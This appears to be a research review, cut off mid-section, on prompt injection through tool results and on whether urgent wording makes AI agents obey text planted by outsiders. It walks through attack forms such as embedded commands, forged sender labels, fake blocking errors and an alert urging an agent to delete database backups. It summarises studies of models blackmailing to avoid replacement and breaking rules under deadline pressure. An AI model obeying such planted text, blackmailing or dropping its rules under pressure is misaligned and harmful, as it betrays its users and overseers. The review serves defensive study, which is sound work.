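# Prompt injection through tool outputs and interface content, and the effect of urgent wording on AI agents

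## How an agent comes to take instructions from the data it reads

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker writes text that a language model should treat as data, and the model follows it as an instruction. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly call a tool, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment service, read the result, and choose their next action. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, including web pages, emails, product reviews, error logs and pop-ups. Anyone who can write in one of those places can try to give the agent instructions. Fraudsters have long used urgency to pressure people, and researchers have begun to test whether urgent wording also makes agents easier to redirect.

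### The agent loop

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent runs. The agent's context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output. At first, the context holds only the system prompt, in which the developer describes the tools and sets rules. The program that runs the agent then adds the user's request and sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a call to a tool. If the model calls a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the context, and sends everything back to the model for another decision. The loop stops when the model answers without calling a tool.

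He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, put the same process in symbols. At step *t* the context is

H_t = (T_u, A_1 … A_{t−1}, O_1 … O_{t−1}),

where T_u is the user's task, the A's are the agent's past actions and the O's are the tool results so far. The model π draws the next action from a probability distribution that depends on all of it: A_t ~ π(· | H_t). An outside attacker cannot touch T_u or π. The attacker can only change one of the O's, but the next action depends on the whole of H_t, so a change to one O can be enough.

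Most agents also keep every tool result until the task is over, so the model rereads a planted sentence at every later decision, as Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTSYS*. They measured the effect on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with attacks planted in the tool results. In tasks that took four rounds, attacks planted in the first round succeeded in 60.5% of attempts, compared with 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and none in the fourth. Wen and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated reading, but the figures alone do not rule out another explanation, that text planted later reaches an agent that has nearly finished its task.

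### One sequence for instructions and data

The context reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In *Explaining prompt injection*, Rijo (2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that works when a website pastes a visitor's input into a database query and the database runs it as code. Engineers solved that problem by passing the input through a separate slot that the database never runs as code. A language model has no such slot, because its instructions and its data are both ordinary language.

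Developers label the parts of a context with special markers that show where the system prompt ends and where a tool result begins, and AI companies train their models to rank the sources. *SoK*, a survey of how attackers build injections (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), summarises the ranking from several companies' documents. The model maker's hard rules come first, then the provider's system prompt, the developer's instructions and the user's messages. Tool results, web pages and retrieved documents have no authority, however commanding their tone. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the ranking is a habit the model learned in training, which Rijo describes as a preference rather than a partition between the sources.

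The agent also cannot simply ignore what its tools return, since it called them to use the results. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on the tool layer in them to a single cause, misplaced trust.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model, for instance to make a company's chatbot reveal its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent will later read on someone else's behalf. The victim is that user, who may have asked for something as low-risk as a summary of the day's email.

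Direct prompt injection came first. By Rijo's account, the company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that one added line could subvert a translation prompt, and the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection". The indirect form dates from February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) observed in *Not what you've signed up for* that everyone had assumed the attacker was the user. They showed that text on a web page, even text invisible to a human visitor, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the assistant read the page. They argued that a model which processes retrieved text is in effect running code from strangers. The systems they attacked are now obsolete, but later work still uses their definition.

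### A command, a false fact, a forged label

An attacker who controls some of the data an agent reads can mislead it in more than one way. The best studied is the embedded command. For example, the attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to forward the user's files, and the agent follows it as if the user had asked.

A false but plausible fact needs no command. *SPA* (2026), a paper on a defence for long-running agents, gives the case of an agent that follows the user's plan exactly and sends the payment to a bank account number that the attacker supplied. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe a related failure that they call judgment manipulation. A research paper praises itself as the best work in its field, and an agent that reviews papers marks it up. They propose a test for it. If J(q, d) is the agent's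 verdict on request q given data d, then adding irrelevant material δ should leave the verdict alone:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

The test works better for flattery than for false information. A false account number is relevant to the payment, and a perfect reasoner with no other source would use it too. The agent needs a second source to catch false information, and better resistance to persuasion will not help.

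The attacker can also forge the label that shows where data came from. An email tool returns each message as a record with fields for sender, subject and body. The agent has reason to rely on the sender field because the mail service fills it in, but a stranger can write anything in the body. Choi and colleagues, who call this attack agent data injection, wrote a message body with punctuation that imitated the end of one record and the start of another. The mail tool passed the body on as plain text, and the model read the single message as two emails, the second apparently from a trusted colleague.

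In their notation, I is the instructions, D_T the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data, and D_A the attacker's addition to D_U. An embedded command succeeds when the model treats D_A as part of I, and a forged label succeeds when the model treats D_A as part of D_T. With a forged label, the agent continues the user's task but uses the attacker's data. A defence that only separates instructions from data can therefore stop an embedded command but miss a forged sender or a false account number.

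### Urgency framing and its neighbours

Urgency framing is wording that presses for quick action. The pressure can come from a deadline, a threatened loss (such as a closed account or a failed delivery), or a blocking step that the agent must supposedly complete before continuing its task.

*The Long Con on the Web* (2026), a study of fraudulent pages aimed at coding agents, treats deadlines and losses as separate devices, but one of its test pages uses both. The page is designed to make the agent send a letter unrelated to its job. It gives a 16:00 deadline for settlement and warns that a batch payment will fail if the deadline passes. It also cites a numbered article of the settlement rules and contrasts the requested step with a slower approval route. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tests agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. In one of its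 attacks, a malicious tool appears to block the task by returning a fake error with instructions attached. In the worked example, the agent follows them, reads the user's personal details and saves a phone number where the attacker wants it.

Importance differs from urgency, although the two often occur together. In *ContextLure*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) rewrote attack messages in separate styles. One stresses the importance of the request, one presses for prompt action, and one adds a claimed consequence or responsibility so that the request seems both urgent and important. Damianakis and Psounis make a similar distinction. They class capital letters and the word "critical" as emphasis, which is a property of the instruction, and real-world time pressure as a reason to comply.

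Authority framing is wording that claims to come from someone entitled to give orders, such as an administrator or a bank. It is the hardest kind of wording to separate from urgent wording because each tends to imply the other. A deadline suggests that somebody set it, and a blocking step suggests a system with the power to block. A single sentence can both claim authority and block the task, as in the memos that Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Claws in Plain Sight*. These memos told an agent that compliance or launch rules required a customer's age and income, when the agent's own policy forbade passing them on.

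Prompt injection experiments often combine several techniques in one text, which makes the effect of urgency hard to isolate. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, compared four styles of injected text. The "authority" style, also described in the paper as "authority/urgency", combined claims of administrator status with markers of importance and override. Any difference between that style and the plain one therefore reflects the whole combination. According to Damianakis and Psounis, AgentDojo's standard attack message poses as the user, sits inside a tag that presents it as a notice to the model, and asks for an extra step before the real task can go ahead. Adding a deadline to that message would add pressure to a text that already has some. In the 4,663 attack templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled from thirteen benchmarks,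 the median template combined three techniques.

A clean test would keep the request fixed and vary urgency and authority independently, producing plain, urgent, authoritative, and both urgent and authoritative versions.

### Attack success rate

Most of the evidence comes as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. He and colleagues define success through a yes-or-no test Φ on the agent's run, which returns 1 if the run meets the attacker's goal. Over N runs the rate is

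ASR = (Φ_1 + Φ_2 + … + Φ_N) / N.

Each study chooses its own Φ and its own runs, and both choices move the number a great deal.

Attack success rates can mislead when they include runs in which the agent never read the planted text. Rashidi planted instructions at different points in the agent's work, using 20 scenarios and the small model GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs when the instructions were in the first tool result and 20% when they were in the second. However, 13 of the 20 runs in the second condition ended before the agent reached the instructions, compared with 2 in the first, and the study counted these as failed attacks. Among runs in which the agent did reach the instructions, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 (67%) and 4 of 7 (57%), so most of the drop came from runs that ended early rather than from agents being less willing to comply.

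Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Rashidi checked tool calls for the attacker's address, file path or other target. Dong and colleagues counted a disclosure as soon as the model wrote a protected detail into a proposed tool call, although no data left the test machine. Other benchmarks check whether the simulated mailbox or bank account has changed.

The tasks and the model matter as much. When Han and colleagues ran the attacks that come with two benchmarks, the attacks succeeded in 20.3% of cases on AgentDojo and 40.8% on InjecAgent. Within AgentDojo, the rate was 12.1% for office tasks and 52.3% for banking. With Han and colleagues' own stronger method, the rate ranged from 11.2% on the model GLM-5.1 to 41.1% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A rate of 40% in one paper and 20% in another is therefore weak evidence that the first paper's attack, or its wording, is stronger.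 A comparison of wordings is trustworthy when it comes from a single study that changes only the wording.

### One alert in three versions

Suppose an engineer asks an on-call agent, which responds first when a computer service goes wrong, to find out why an online shop's checkout is slow and fix it. The agent calls a tool that reads the monitoring dashboard, which shows the service's telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that the system records about itself). The results include an alert.

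In the neutral version, the alert lists the orders database's disk as 91% full. The program adds the alert to the context, and the model reads it along with the engineer's request. A sensible next step is another tool call to see what is taking up the space. The alert contains no instruction, so it is not an injection. It is ordinary data if the figure is right, and misleading data that will send the agent to look in the wrong place if someone has tampered with the figure.

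The urgent version has the same figure and adds that the database will stop taking orders in ten minutes and that the shop will lose every order after that. The loop runs as before until the model's next decision, where any effect of the urgency would show. The agent might skip the check on what fills the disk, or act without asking the engineer. This version is still not an injection, because it contains no instruction to the agent. Genuine alerts often read like this, and when they are true the agent ought to hurry. If an outsider invented the deadline, the alert is misleading data of the kind that influences the agent's judgment.

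The last version is also urgent, and it includes a fix: delete the volume that holds the database's backups. The model may then call the deletion tool. If it does, the program carries out the call, a success message is added to the context, and the agent may well tell the engineer that the problem is solved. If an outsider wrote that line, this is an indirect prompt injection. Rewording the line as a statement of fact would not change that, since Damianakis and Psounis also class such a statement as an instruction when it works as one.

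The engineer's request for a repair does not authorise everything the alert recommends. A useful test from He and colleagues imagines a user who tells an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it is not. The agent may use the page to choose between Alice and Bob, but not as a reason to email Carol. Similarly, it may use the alert to learn about the fault, but the engineer's request gives the alert no authority over the backups. If the engineer had told the agent to carry out whatever the alert recommended, He and colleagues would exclude the case from their definition of what a defence must stop, because the user had handed the decision over.

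Whether the text is an attack also depends on who wrote it. If a colleague wrote the bad advice in good faith, it is a mistake rather than an attack, although the loop runs the same way and the backups are still lost. An outsider may need very little access to write such text. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) considers an attacker who controls only the text field that names a measurement's source. It treats this case as a hybrid of direct and indirect injection because the field reaches the model through the agent's own input pipeline.

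The category does not determine the harm, either. An alert that falsely lists the backups as leftover duplicates, without suggesting a fix, could lead to the same deletion, but it would count only as a false fact.

These three alerts are not enough to test whether urgency makes an injection more likely to succeed. The neutral and urgent alerts differ only in urgency, so comparing them shows how urgency affects the agent's handling of a fault. The alert with the harmful fix differs from the neutral one in both urgency and the fix it names, so comparing those two cannot separate the effects. An experimenter also needs a fourth alert that names the same harmful fix in a calm tone.

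## Proposed explanations of why models obey such text and why urgency might matter

Researchers have proposed several explanations of why a model acts on an instruction in a tool result, and these lead to different expectations about urgency. Under some, urgent wording by itself makes the model more likely to obey. Under others, it matters only when it makes the text resemble a user's message or seem to block the task. One can also argue that urgency should make a model less likely to obey, because it is so common in scams.

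### Confusion about who is speaking

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that a model judges who wrote a passage by how it sounds rather than by the markers around a tool result. On this account, a command on a web page works because it reads like something a user would type, and the model then gives it a user's authority.

To test this, they looked at hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token on the way to its output. They took ordinary web text and wrapped identical copies of it in the markers for five roles: system prompt, user, tool result, the model's answer and the model's private reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a token's hidden state h_t which markers surrounded it. Because the wording was the same in all five cases, the probe could learn only the trace that the markers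 leave. For the user's role it gives

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t),

the probability that token t belongs to a user's message. Ye and colleagues next took user messages from 200 real conversations and put them inside the markers for a tool result. If the markers settled the matter, Userness would have fallen to about zero. In the four open models they tested, it stayed between 76% and 88%.

Userness also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues placed the same command, to upload a file of secrets, inside 212 templates, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts against an agent summarising a web page, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-Userness group and 70% in the highest.

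In another experiment, they forged passages of private reasoning that justified harmful requests. The forgeries succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after a second model reworded them to remove the target model's characteristic phrasing while keeping the argument the same. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), which is hard to explain if success depended on the quality of the argument.

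These experiments changed the text and not the hidden states themselves, so a template that raises Userness might increase compliance by some other route. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, intervened directly. Russinovich compared runs in which a model followed an injected instruction with runs in which it resisted, and computed the average difference between their hidden states. That difference is a direction, and steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of it while the model runs. Adding it raised the share of injected instructions that Llama-3.1-8B followed from 13.5% to 55.8%, and the share for GLM-4.5-Air from 62% to 83%. Random directions never raised it. (Subtracting the direction is a proposed defence.)

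So something inside these models corresponds to treating text as an instruction, and it affects what they do. It may not be a judgement about the speaker. Russinovich found that a signal for role was causally tied to following injections in one model but not in another. A model can also register a conflict between instructions and still resolve it the wrong way. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with system prompts and user messages that contradicted each other. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of the conflicts, although a probe could detect a signal about the conflict in its hidden states. Models may handle conflicts involving tool results differently.

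If role confusion is the whole explanation, urgent wording should raise compliance only where it makes a passage sound more like the user or the developer. An anxious first-person request might do that, but a deadline in the flat style of a monitoring alert might not, since real tool results sound like that. An experimenter could test this by measuring Userness on neutral and urgent versions of the same request. Ye and colleagues designed their templates to vary formatting, separators and the stated role rather than urgency, so their results don't settle the question.

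### An obstacle to the task

An agent might recognize that a message is part of a web page and still act on it, because doing so seems necessary to reach the user's goal. AI companies train models to follow instructions and finish tasks, and a fake error message that calls for one more step looks like part of the work. Damianakis and Psounis use the term "task embedding" for one version of this, in which the attacker's request appears as a step in the user's own task. They attribute it partly to the instruction following that models learn in training.

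*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) attributes pressure to the agent's situation rather than to the wording of a prompt. The pressure builds during a task as following the rules takes more effort or time, or becomes impossible. The agent then breaks the rules even though it knows what they are.

If this explanation is right, the content of the deadline matters more than its tone. In the slow checkout example, a warning that the shop will soon stop taking orders bears directly on the repair the engineer asked for. The agent should ignore an equally urgent message about an unclaimed parcel, because it is unrelated to the repair. A calm message that blocks the task should work nearly as well as an urgent one.

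Urgent wording alone can sometimes change how agents behave. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated under a time limit. Some saw a countdown at every turn, while others saw only a short reminder that the deadline was near and that they should act with urgency. Agents with the reminder closed the most deals, followed by those with the countdown and then those with neither, even though the reminder did not include the time left. But reaching a deal was the agents' assigned task, so the result shows only that urgent wording can speed up legitimate work. It does not show that urgency makes agents follow instructions from an outsider.

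*When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the explanation. It tested how eight kinds of task pressure affected whether models took a risky path, and most had little effect. When a failure was permanent, added pressure reduced risky behaviour more often than it increased it. When the model only had to wait, the reverse was true. A simple version of the explanation would predict the opposite, because a permanent failure is the bigger obstacle.

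### Pressure learned from human writing

Urgent wording may affect models because they learn from text written by people, who hurry when a bank threatens to close their account. Damianakis and Psounis build this idea into PIAtlas, their taxonomy of how attackers construct injected text. It has six classes, one for each part of the text that an attacker can change without changing the request: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation the model is supposed to be in, and the form of the response.

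"Urgency and threat" is one of seven techniques in the class called Social Engineering, which covers the reasons given to a model for complying. The others are claims of authority, emotional appeals, pretexts, commitment, social proof, and argument and obligation. Damianakis and Psounis attribute the force of the whole class partly to a susceptibility to social pressure that models inherit from human writing, and partly to the helpfulness that training instils. The second cause overlaps with the task-completion explanation, so evidence that urgency works would not by itself show that inherited susceptibility is the cause.

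PIAtlas classifies attack texts and does not measure how models respond to them. About 29% of the benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled combine social engineering with instruction manipulation. This is good evidence that attack writers expect persuasion to help, but it only weakly supports the claim that persuasion works.

If models have inherited the human response to urgency, urgent wording should raise compliance in many settings, even when the text doesn't sound like the user or block the agent's task. Believable threats should also work better than vague ones.

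One way to look for inherited responses is to give models a test designed for people. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) used the Kirby questionnaire, which offers choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The answers yield a discount rate k in the formula

V = A / (1 + kD),

where V is the present value of a reward A that arrives after a delay D. A higher k means less patience. Across seven models, pressure wording raised k 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation. When the same models had already answered the questions and the pressure came as a follow-up, k rose 12.6-fold. A scenario that described strain without mentioning pressure raised k only 1.4-fold, and even that effect disappeared once the analysis left out answers that gave the same letter to every item.

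The study interprets most of the original effect as a response to a conversational cue, with the model taking a repeated question as a request for a different answer. The 2.8-fold rise seen in fresh conversations needs another explanation. Inherited impatience is one candidate, but behaviour that resembles that of a person under stress can have a more ordinary cause.

The direction of the effect also varies. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line* tested whether stating the stakes made models distort information. Mentioning an incentive lowered the average rate of distortion from 36.7% to 32.5%. Displaying the consequences raised distortion about as often as it lowered it, and stressing the goal raised it for medical claims but lowered it for album sales. None of these conditions is the same as a deadline in a tool result, but the mixed results make it unlikely that models respond the same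 way to every kind of pressuring language.

### Pressure as a change of internal state

Urgent wording might also shift a model's hidden states in a way that makes the model more likely to comply. This could happen whether or not the model feels anything. Experiments have mostly tested separately whether the wording causes the shift and whether the shift causes compliance.

Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, measured the first step on a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B. The model attempted coding tasks with impossible constraints and then received one of eight follow-up messages. For each type of message c, Usman compared the average hidden state h̄_c with the average after a calm message:

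v_c = h̄_c − h̄_calm.

The urgent message, which reported an outage that was hurting real users, produced the largest shift in the model's hidden states (a v_c of length 41.0). The smallest shift, 24.1, came from a message that Usman labelled "pressure", which gave the model permission to take a narrow shortcut. Yet the model's replies contained signs of a shortcut in 11 of 20 runs after the permissive message, 3 of 20 after the urgent one and none after the calm one. Permission affected behaviour more than urgency did, and the size of the internal shift was a poor predictor of behaviour. Usman took the hidden states from the model's replies, so the shift may partly reflect what the model had just written rather than a state that led to it.

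Steering experiments test the second step. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* is a case study of Gemma 3 12B, a somewhat larger open model. In the scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 67% of runs. The experimenter computed a direction from 20 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair describing a situation desperately and the other describing it calmly. Steering towards calm cut the blackmail rate to 13%, and steering towards desperation raised it to 80%.

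With 15 to 20 runs per condition, the fall is substantial, but the rise is only two or three runs. Doubling the calm steering eliminated blackmail and left 73% of the outputs coherent. Random directions of the same strength made the model produce gibberish, so the effect is probably not just disruption. The experimenter thinks the emotional interpretation has only about even odds of being right. The desperate direction overlaps heavily with another one that predicted blackmail but did not control it, and the two experiments differed in where and how strongly they steered the model.

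Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered the model Qwen3-8B along three scales from psychology: valence (how positive a feeling is), arousal (how activated) and dominance (how much in control). Urgency plausibly means higher arousal and more negative valence, and those two changes may have opposite effects on their safety test. Lowering arousal cut the probability of unsafe output by 21.7% compared with the neutral setting, while making valence more negative cut it by 52.7%. In an agent, moderately raised arousal improved the overall success rate by 16.7%, even though the agent revised its plans 46% less often, which looks like haste. Many of the effects reversed at more extreme settings, so these results don't show that more pressure means more risk.

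The weakness of this explanation is that steering changes a model's hidden states directly, and ordinary wording may never change them that much. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), steering along a "pain" direction led models to press a button that did nothing but harm. When the experimenters instead used 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model, none of the 560 first choices was that button. The button is an extreme option, and hostile wording might still produce milder harm. In the same study, steering along a "fear" direction, which seems closer to urgency, led to the harmful choice in 3–16% of trials, no more than random directions did (8–19%).

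Even if an agent clearly represents fear, the fear might not be its own. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear and attribute it to a fictional character or a user. An agent that reads a panicked email may be representing the sender's panic, as any competent reader would, without this affecting what it does next.

An agent's own account of why it complied, such as a statement that a deadline put it under strain, is poor evidence of the actual reason. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four commercial models an impossible task and required them to rate their own strain with every tool call. One tool was described as resetting the model's internal state, but it did nothing for the task. After the models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points on a seven-point scale, even though no run succeeded.

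If the internal-state explanation is right, urgent wording should raise compliance to the extent that it moves the model towards something like desperation, and steering the model back towards calm should remove the increase. If the wording mainly makes valence more negative, a decrease in compliance would also be consistent with the results of Sun and colleagues.

### Urgency as a warning sign

Urgent wording could make an injection easier to recognise, and so less effective than a neutral one. Training data includes many warnings about scams, which commonly use false deadlines, and AI companies also train models to resist known attacks.

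Ye and colleagues distinguish between models that resist an attack because they perceive the true source of the text and models that resist because the request matches a pattern from training. They call the second kind of resistance "attack memorization" and argue that current models depend on it. In their test with an agent that could reach a file of secrets, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Adding forged reasoning, a less familiar trick, raised success to between 56% and 70%. If models do rely on familiar patterns, an urgent deadline is likely to match one, which would make the injection easier to resist.

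Other evidence for this view is indirect. Anthropic tells its Claude models to bear in mind that people sometimes claim a profession or a legitimate purpose to get harmful help. That guidance is about who people say they are, and applying the same suspicion to deadlines in tool results is an extrapolation. Russinovich searched for injections that would get past the steering defence and found some with bland wording, which suggests that bland text can produce a weaker internal signal. But that search attacked a defended model, so it does not show that urgent text fails against an undefended one. Damianakis and Psounis describe a real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that phrased its instructions as routine steps for the human reader. Copilot included a classifier that screened for attacks, and avoiding detection by it may explain the calm wording better than anything about the model itself.

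On this view, urgency should lower compliance most in models with the most training against attacks, and stock urgent phrases should get less compliance than specific, plausible ones. A ten-minute deadline that fits the rest of the monitoring data might arouse no suspicion. An experiment that tests only one urgent phrase could therefore find that urgency lowers compliance, even if a different phrase would have raised it.

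Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same model, and an average effect near zero might result from increases for some messages and decreases for others. Only the role confusion and internal-state explanations are based on measurements inside models. The other explanations are interpretations of how models behave or how attackers write. Of the internal studies described here, only Usman's measured the effect of urgent wording.

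| Explanation | Predicted compliance with urgent wording, compared with neutral | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion about who is speaking | Unchanged, unless urgency makes the text sound more like the user or developer | Internal measurements and steering |
| Obstacle to the task | Higher if the urgency concerns the user's own task, otherwise little change | Behaviour |
| Pressure learned from human writing | Higher in most settings, especially with believable threats | Behaviour and the content of attack texts |
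| Change of internal state | Higher if the wording moves the model towards "desperate", but possibly lower if it mainly makes valence negative | Internal measurements and steering |
| Warning sign | Lower, especially for stock phrases and heavily trained models | Behaviour |

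## Experiments on urgent wording in users' requests and decision problems

Most of the explanations above assume that urgent wording affects models. Researchers can test this without an attacker by adding urgency to a user's request, the description of a choice, or the situation in which an agent works. Models often behaved differently when urgency was added, but few of these experiments separate urgency from other kinds of pressure.

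### Harmful requests in six forms

Kim (2026) ran the most direct test in *Same Intent, Different Actions*. Kim took 52 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, paired each with a harmless task on a related topic, and adapted them all into Korean. In one pair, the harmful task is to find private files on a computer and secretly send them elsewhere, and the harmless task is to write a checklist for preventing data leaks.

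Each request came in six forms: neutral, polite, indirect, authoritative, urgent, and one in which the user offered to take responsibility. The forms differed only in a fixed opening phrase. In the urgent form, the user mentioned a delay, called for immediate action and told the agent to leave procedural checks until later.

Kim ran every request three times on each of three open models, Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B, in a simulated environment that allowed up to four tool calls. A run counted as unsafe if the agent's tool calls broke the environment's rules, for example by reading a restricted file without approval. In all three models, the urgent form had the highest unsafe rate of the six forms of request.

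| Model | Unsafe: neutral | Unsafe: urgent | Unsafe: urgent, checks kept | Unsafe: control for "checks kept" | Harmless tasks completed: neutral | Harmless tasks completed: urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 5.8% | 7.7% | 2.6% | 11.5% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.9% | 10.3% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 10.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 15.4% | 8.3% | 6.4% | 55.1% | 29.5% |

Each unsafe rate covers 156 runs, so the gap for Qwen3-32B is 24 unsafe runs against 8.

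When the models had no tools and could only write an answer, Kim's scorer marked none of their answers unsafe. The scorer searched for expressions of compliance and refusal, but a written refusal does not reliably show what an agent did. In one run with tools, Qwen3-8B replied that it could not carry out the request, although it had read a restricted file.

The urgent phrase combines time pressure with permission to skip checks. Korean speakers rated a sample of the prompts and gave the urgent ones 4.6 out of 5 for how strongly they suggested bypassing procedure. Kim therefore wrote a second urgent phrase that conveys time pressure but keeps the required procedures, and compared it with a control phrase of similar length. With the second phrase, the unsafe rates of the two larger models were about half what they had been with the original, but the rates of all three models were still higher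 than with the control.

These differences come from very few tasks. Kim used a sign test, which drops the tasks where both phrases gave the same result and calculates how likely a split at least as uneven among the rest would be if each were equally likely to favor either phrase. For each of the two smaller models, only three tasks differed, all with more unsafe runs under urgency. The smallest p-value that three tasks can produce is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, so the test could not reach significance. For Qwen3-32B, six tasks differed in one direction and four in the other (p = 0.754). The experiment was too small to show whether urgency matters once the permission to skip checks is removed.

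The control phrase asks the agent to review the request calmly, so it may have made the agent more careful than a neutral phrase would have. In the main experiment's harmful tasks, the description of the environment included a label naming the form of the request. Kim acknowledges that the results do not separate the effect of the label from that of the wording.

Urgent wording might simply make an agent more likely to use its tools. This would fit the results for the two smaller models, which also completed far more of the harmless tasks under urgent wording. It doesn't fit the results for Qwen3-32B, whose success on harmless tasks fell from 55.1% to 29.5% while its unsafe rate tripled. It also doesn't fit the results for the offer to take responsibility, under which Qwen3-8B completed 94.2% of the harmless tasks but was unsafe in only 0.6% of runs on the harmful ones.

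Kim also tested 20 of the harmful tasks in other settings, using the phrase that keeps the checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was unsafe in five urgent runs (12.5%) and two control runs (5%). With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B was unsafe in no urgent runs and one control run.

### A countdown in the request

Kim's text-only result does not hold for every model and request. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make regulated drugs and chemicals. The models had no tools. They picked six substances for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so wording could raise or lower compliance. In Kim's text-only test, wording could not lower the unsafe rate, which was already zero with neutral wording.

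For each of seven principles of persuasion, Meincke and colleagues compared a prompt that used the principle with a similar one that did not. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

The principle closest to urgency was scarcity. Here the request was formatted as a message from one computer program to another, and the persuasive version added fields showing that the system would restart in less than 90 seconds. Compliance rose from 54% to 63%, with 9,000 conversations for each version, so the rise is very unlikely to be chance. However, the control message had no fields about the system's state, so some of the rise could come from the extra technical detail, which may have made the fake program more convincing.

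Prompts that used authority raised compliance by a similar amount, from 25% to 35%. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles on these figures, because the effect depended heavily on how they worded each principle. The models sometimes detected the persuasion attempt, and in one case its reasoning included the remark that the user was trying to "butter me up". Flattery still raised compliance on average, from 19% to 26%.

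### Choices with near or distant consequences

A deadline in a request also shows the model what the user wants. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by changing only how soon the consequences of a choice seem to arrive. Models first chose between two options in moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. The researchers then reworded the options so that the rejected one had consequences "right now" or "this week" and the chosen one had consequences months away or in the long run.

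They counted how often the model switched:

flip rate = (number of changed decisions) / (number of decisions).

Models also change their decisions when a prompt is merely paraphrased, so Hwang and colleagues used plain paraphrases as a baseline. The temporal wording flipped 30.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's decisions, compared with 23.3% for paraphrases. The rates were 23.0% and 15.9% for Mistral-7B, and 37.9% and 19.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. In every model, paraphrases flipped at least half as many decisions as the temporal wording did.

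Most of the remaining effect came from a few areas, above all medical triage, where temporal wording flipped 78.8% of Llama's decisions and 56.0% of Mistral's, compared with 42.2% and 12.5% for paraphrases. In moral dilemmas, temporal wording flipped fewer of both models' decisions than paraphrasing did. Some of the triage flips may be sensible, since triage is where immediacy ought to matter most. Hwang and colleagues designed the rewording to preserve the facts, but a doctor who learns that one patient will suffer now and another in several months has a good reason to treat the first one.

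The researchers also translated the models' hidden states into the words they most resembled. Under temporal wording, "immediate" and "instantly" stood out in Mistral, which suggests that the model represents immediacy while it decides. Asking the models to judge objectively did not help. Flip rates under temporal wording rose above 50% in all three models, about the rate random answers would give.

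Changes in wording that add no urgency can have much larger effects. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) described the same vote in two logically equivalent ways. Across 82 models, the share of answers choosing the cooperative option was 4.3% with one description and 68.8% with the other. A difference in results between an urgent prompt and a single neutral one is therefore weak evidence about the effect of urgency in particular.

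### Agents that cannot finish in time

Other experiments build the pressure into the agent's task. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* tested high-pressure tasks in which the user's goal conflicted with a rule, such as a ban on flights when only a flight would meet the deadline. The main measure was the share of applicable rules that the agent followed, averaged over the steps of the task. It fell in all five models, for example from 0.711 to 0.545 for GPT-4o and from 0.692 to 0.468 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's rate of reaching the goal, which included cases where it broke a rule to do so, rose from 0.609 to 0.690.

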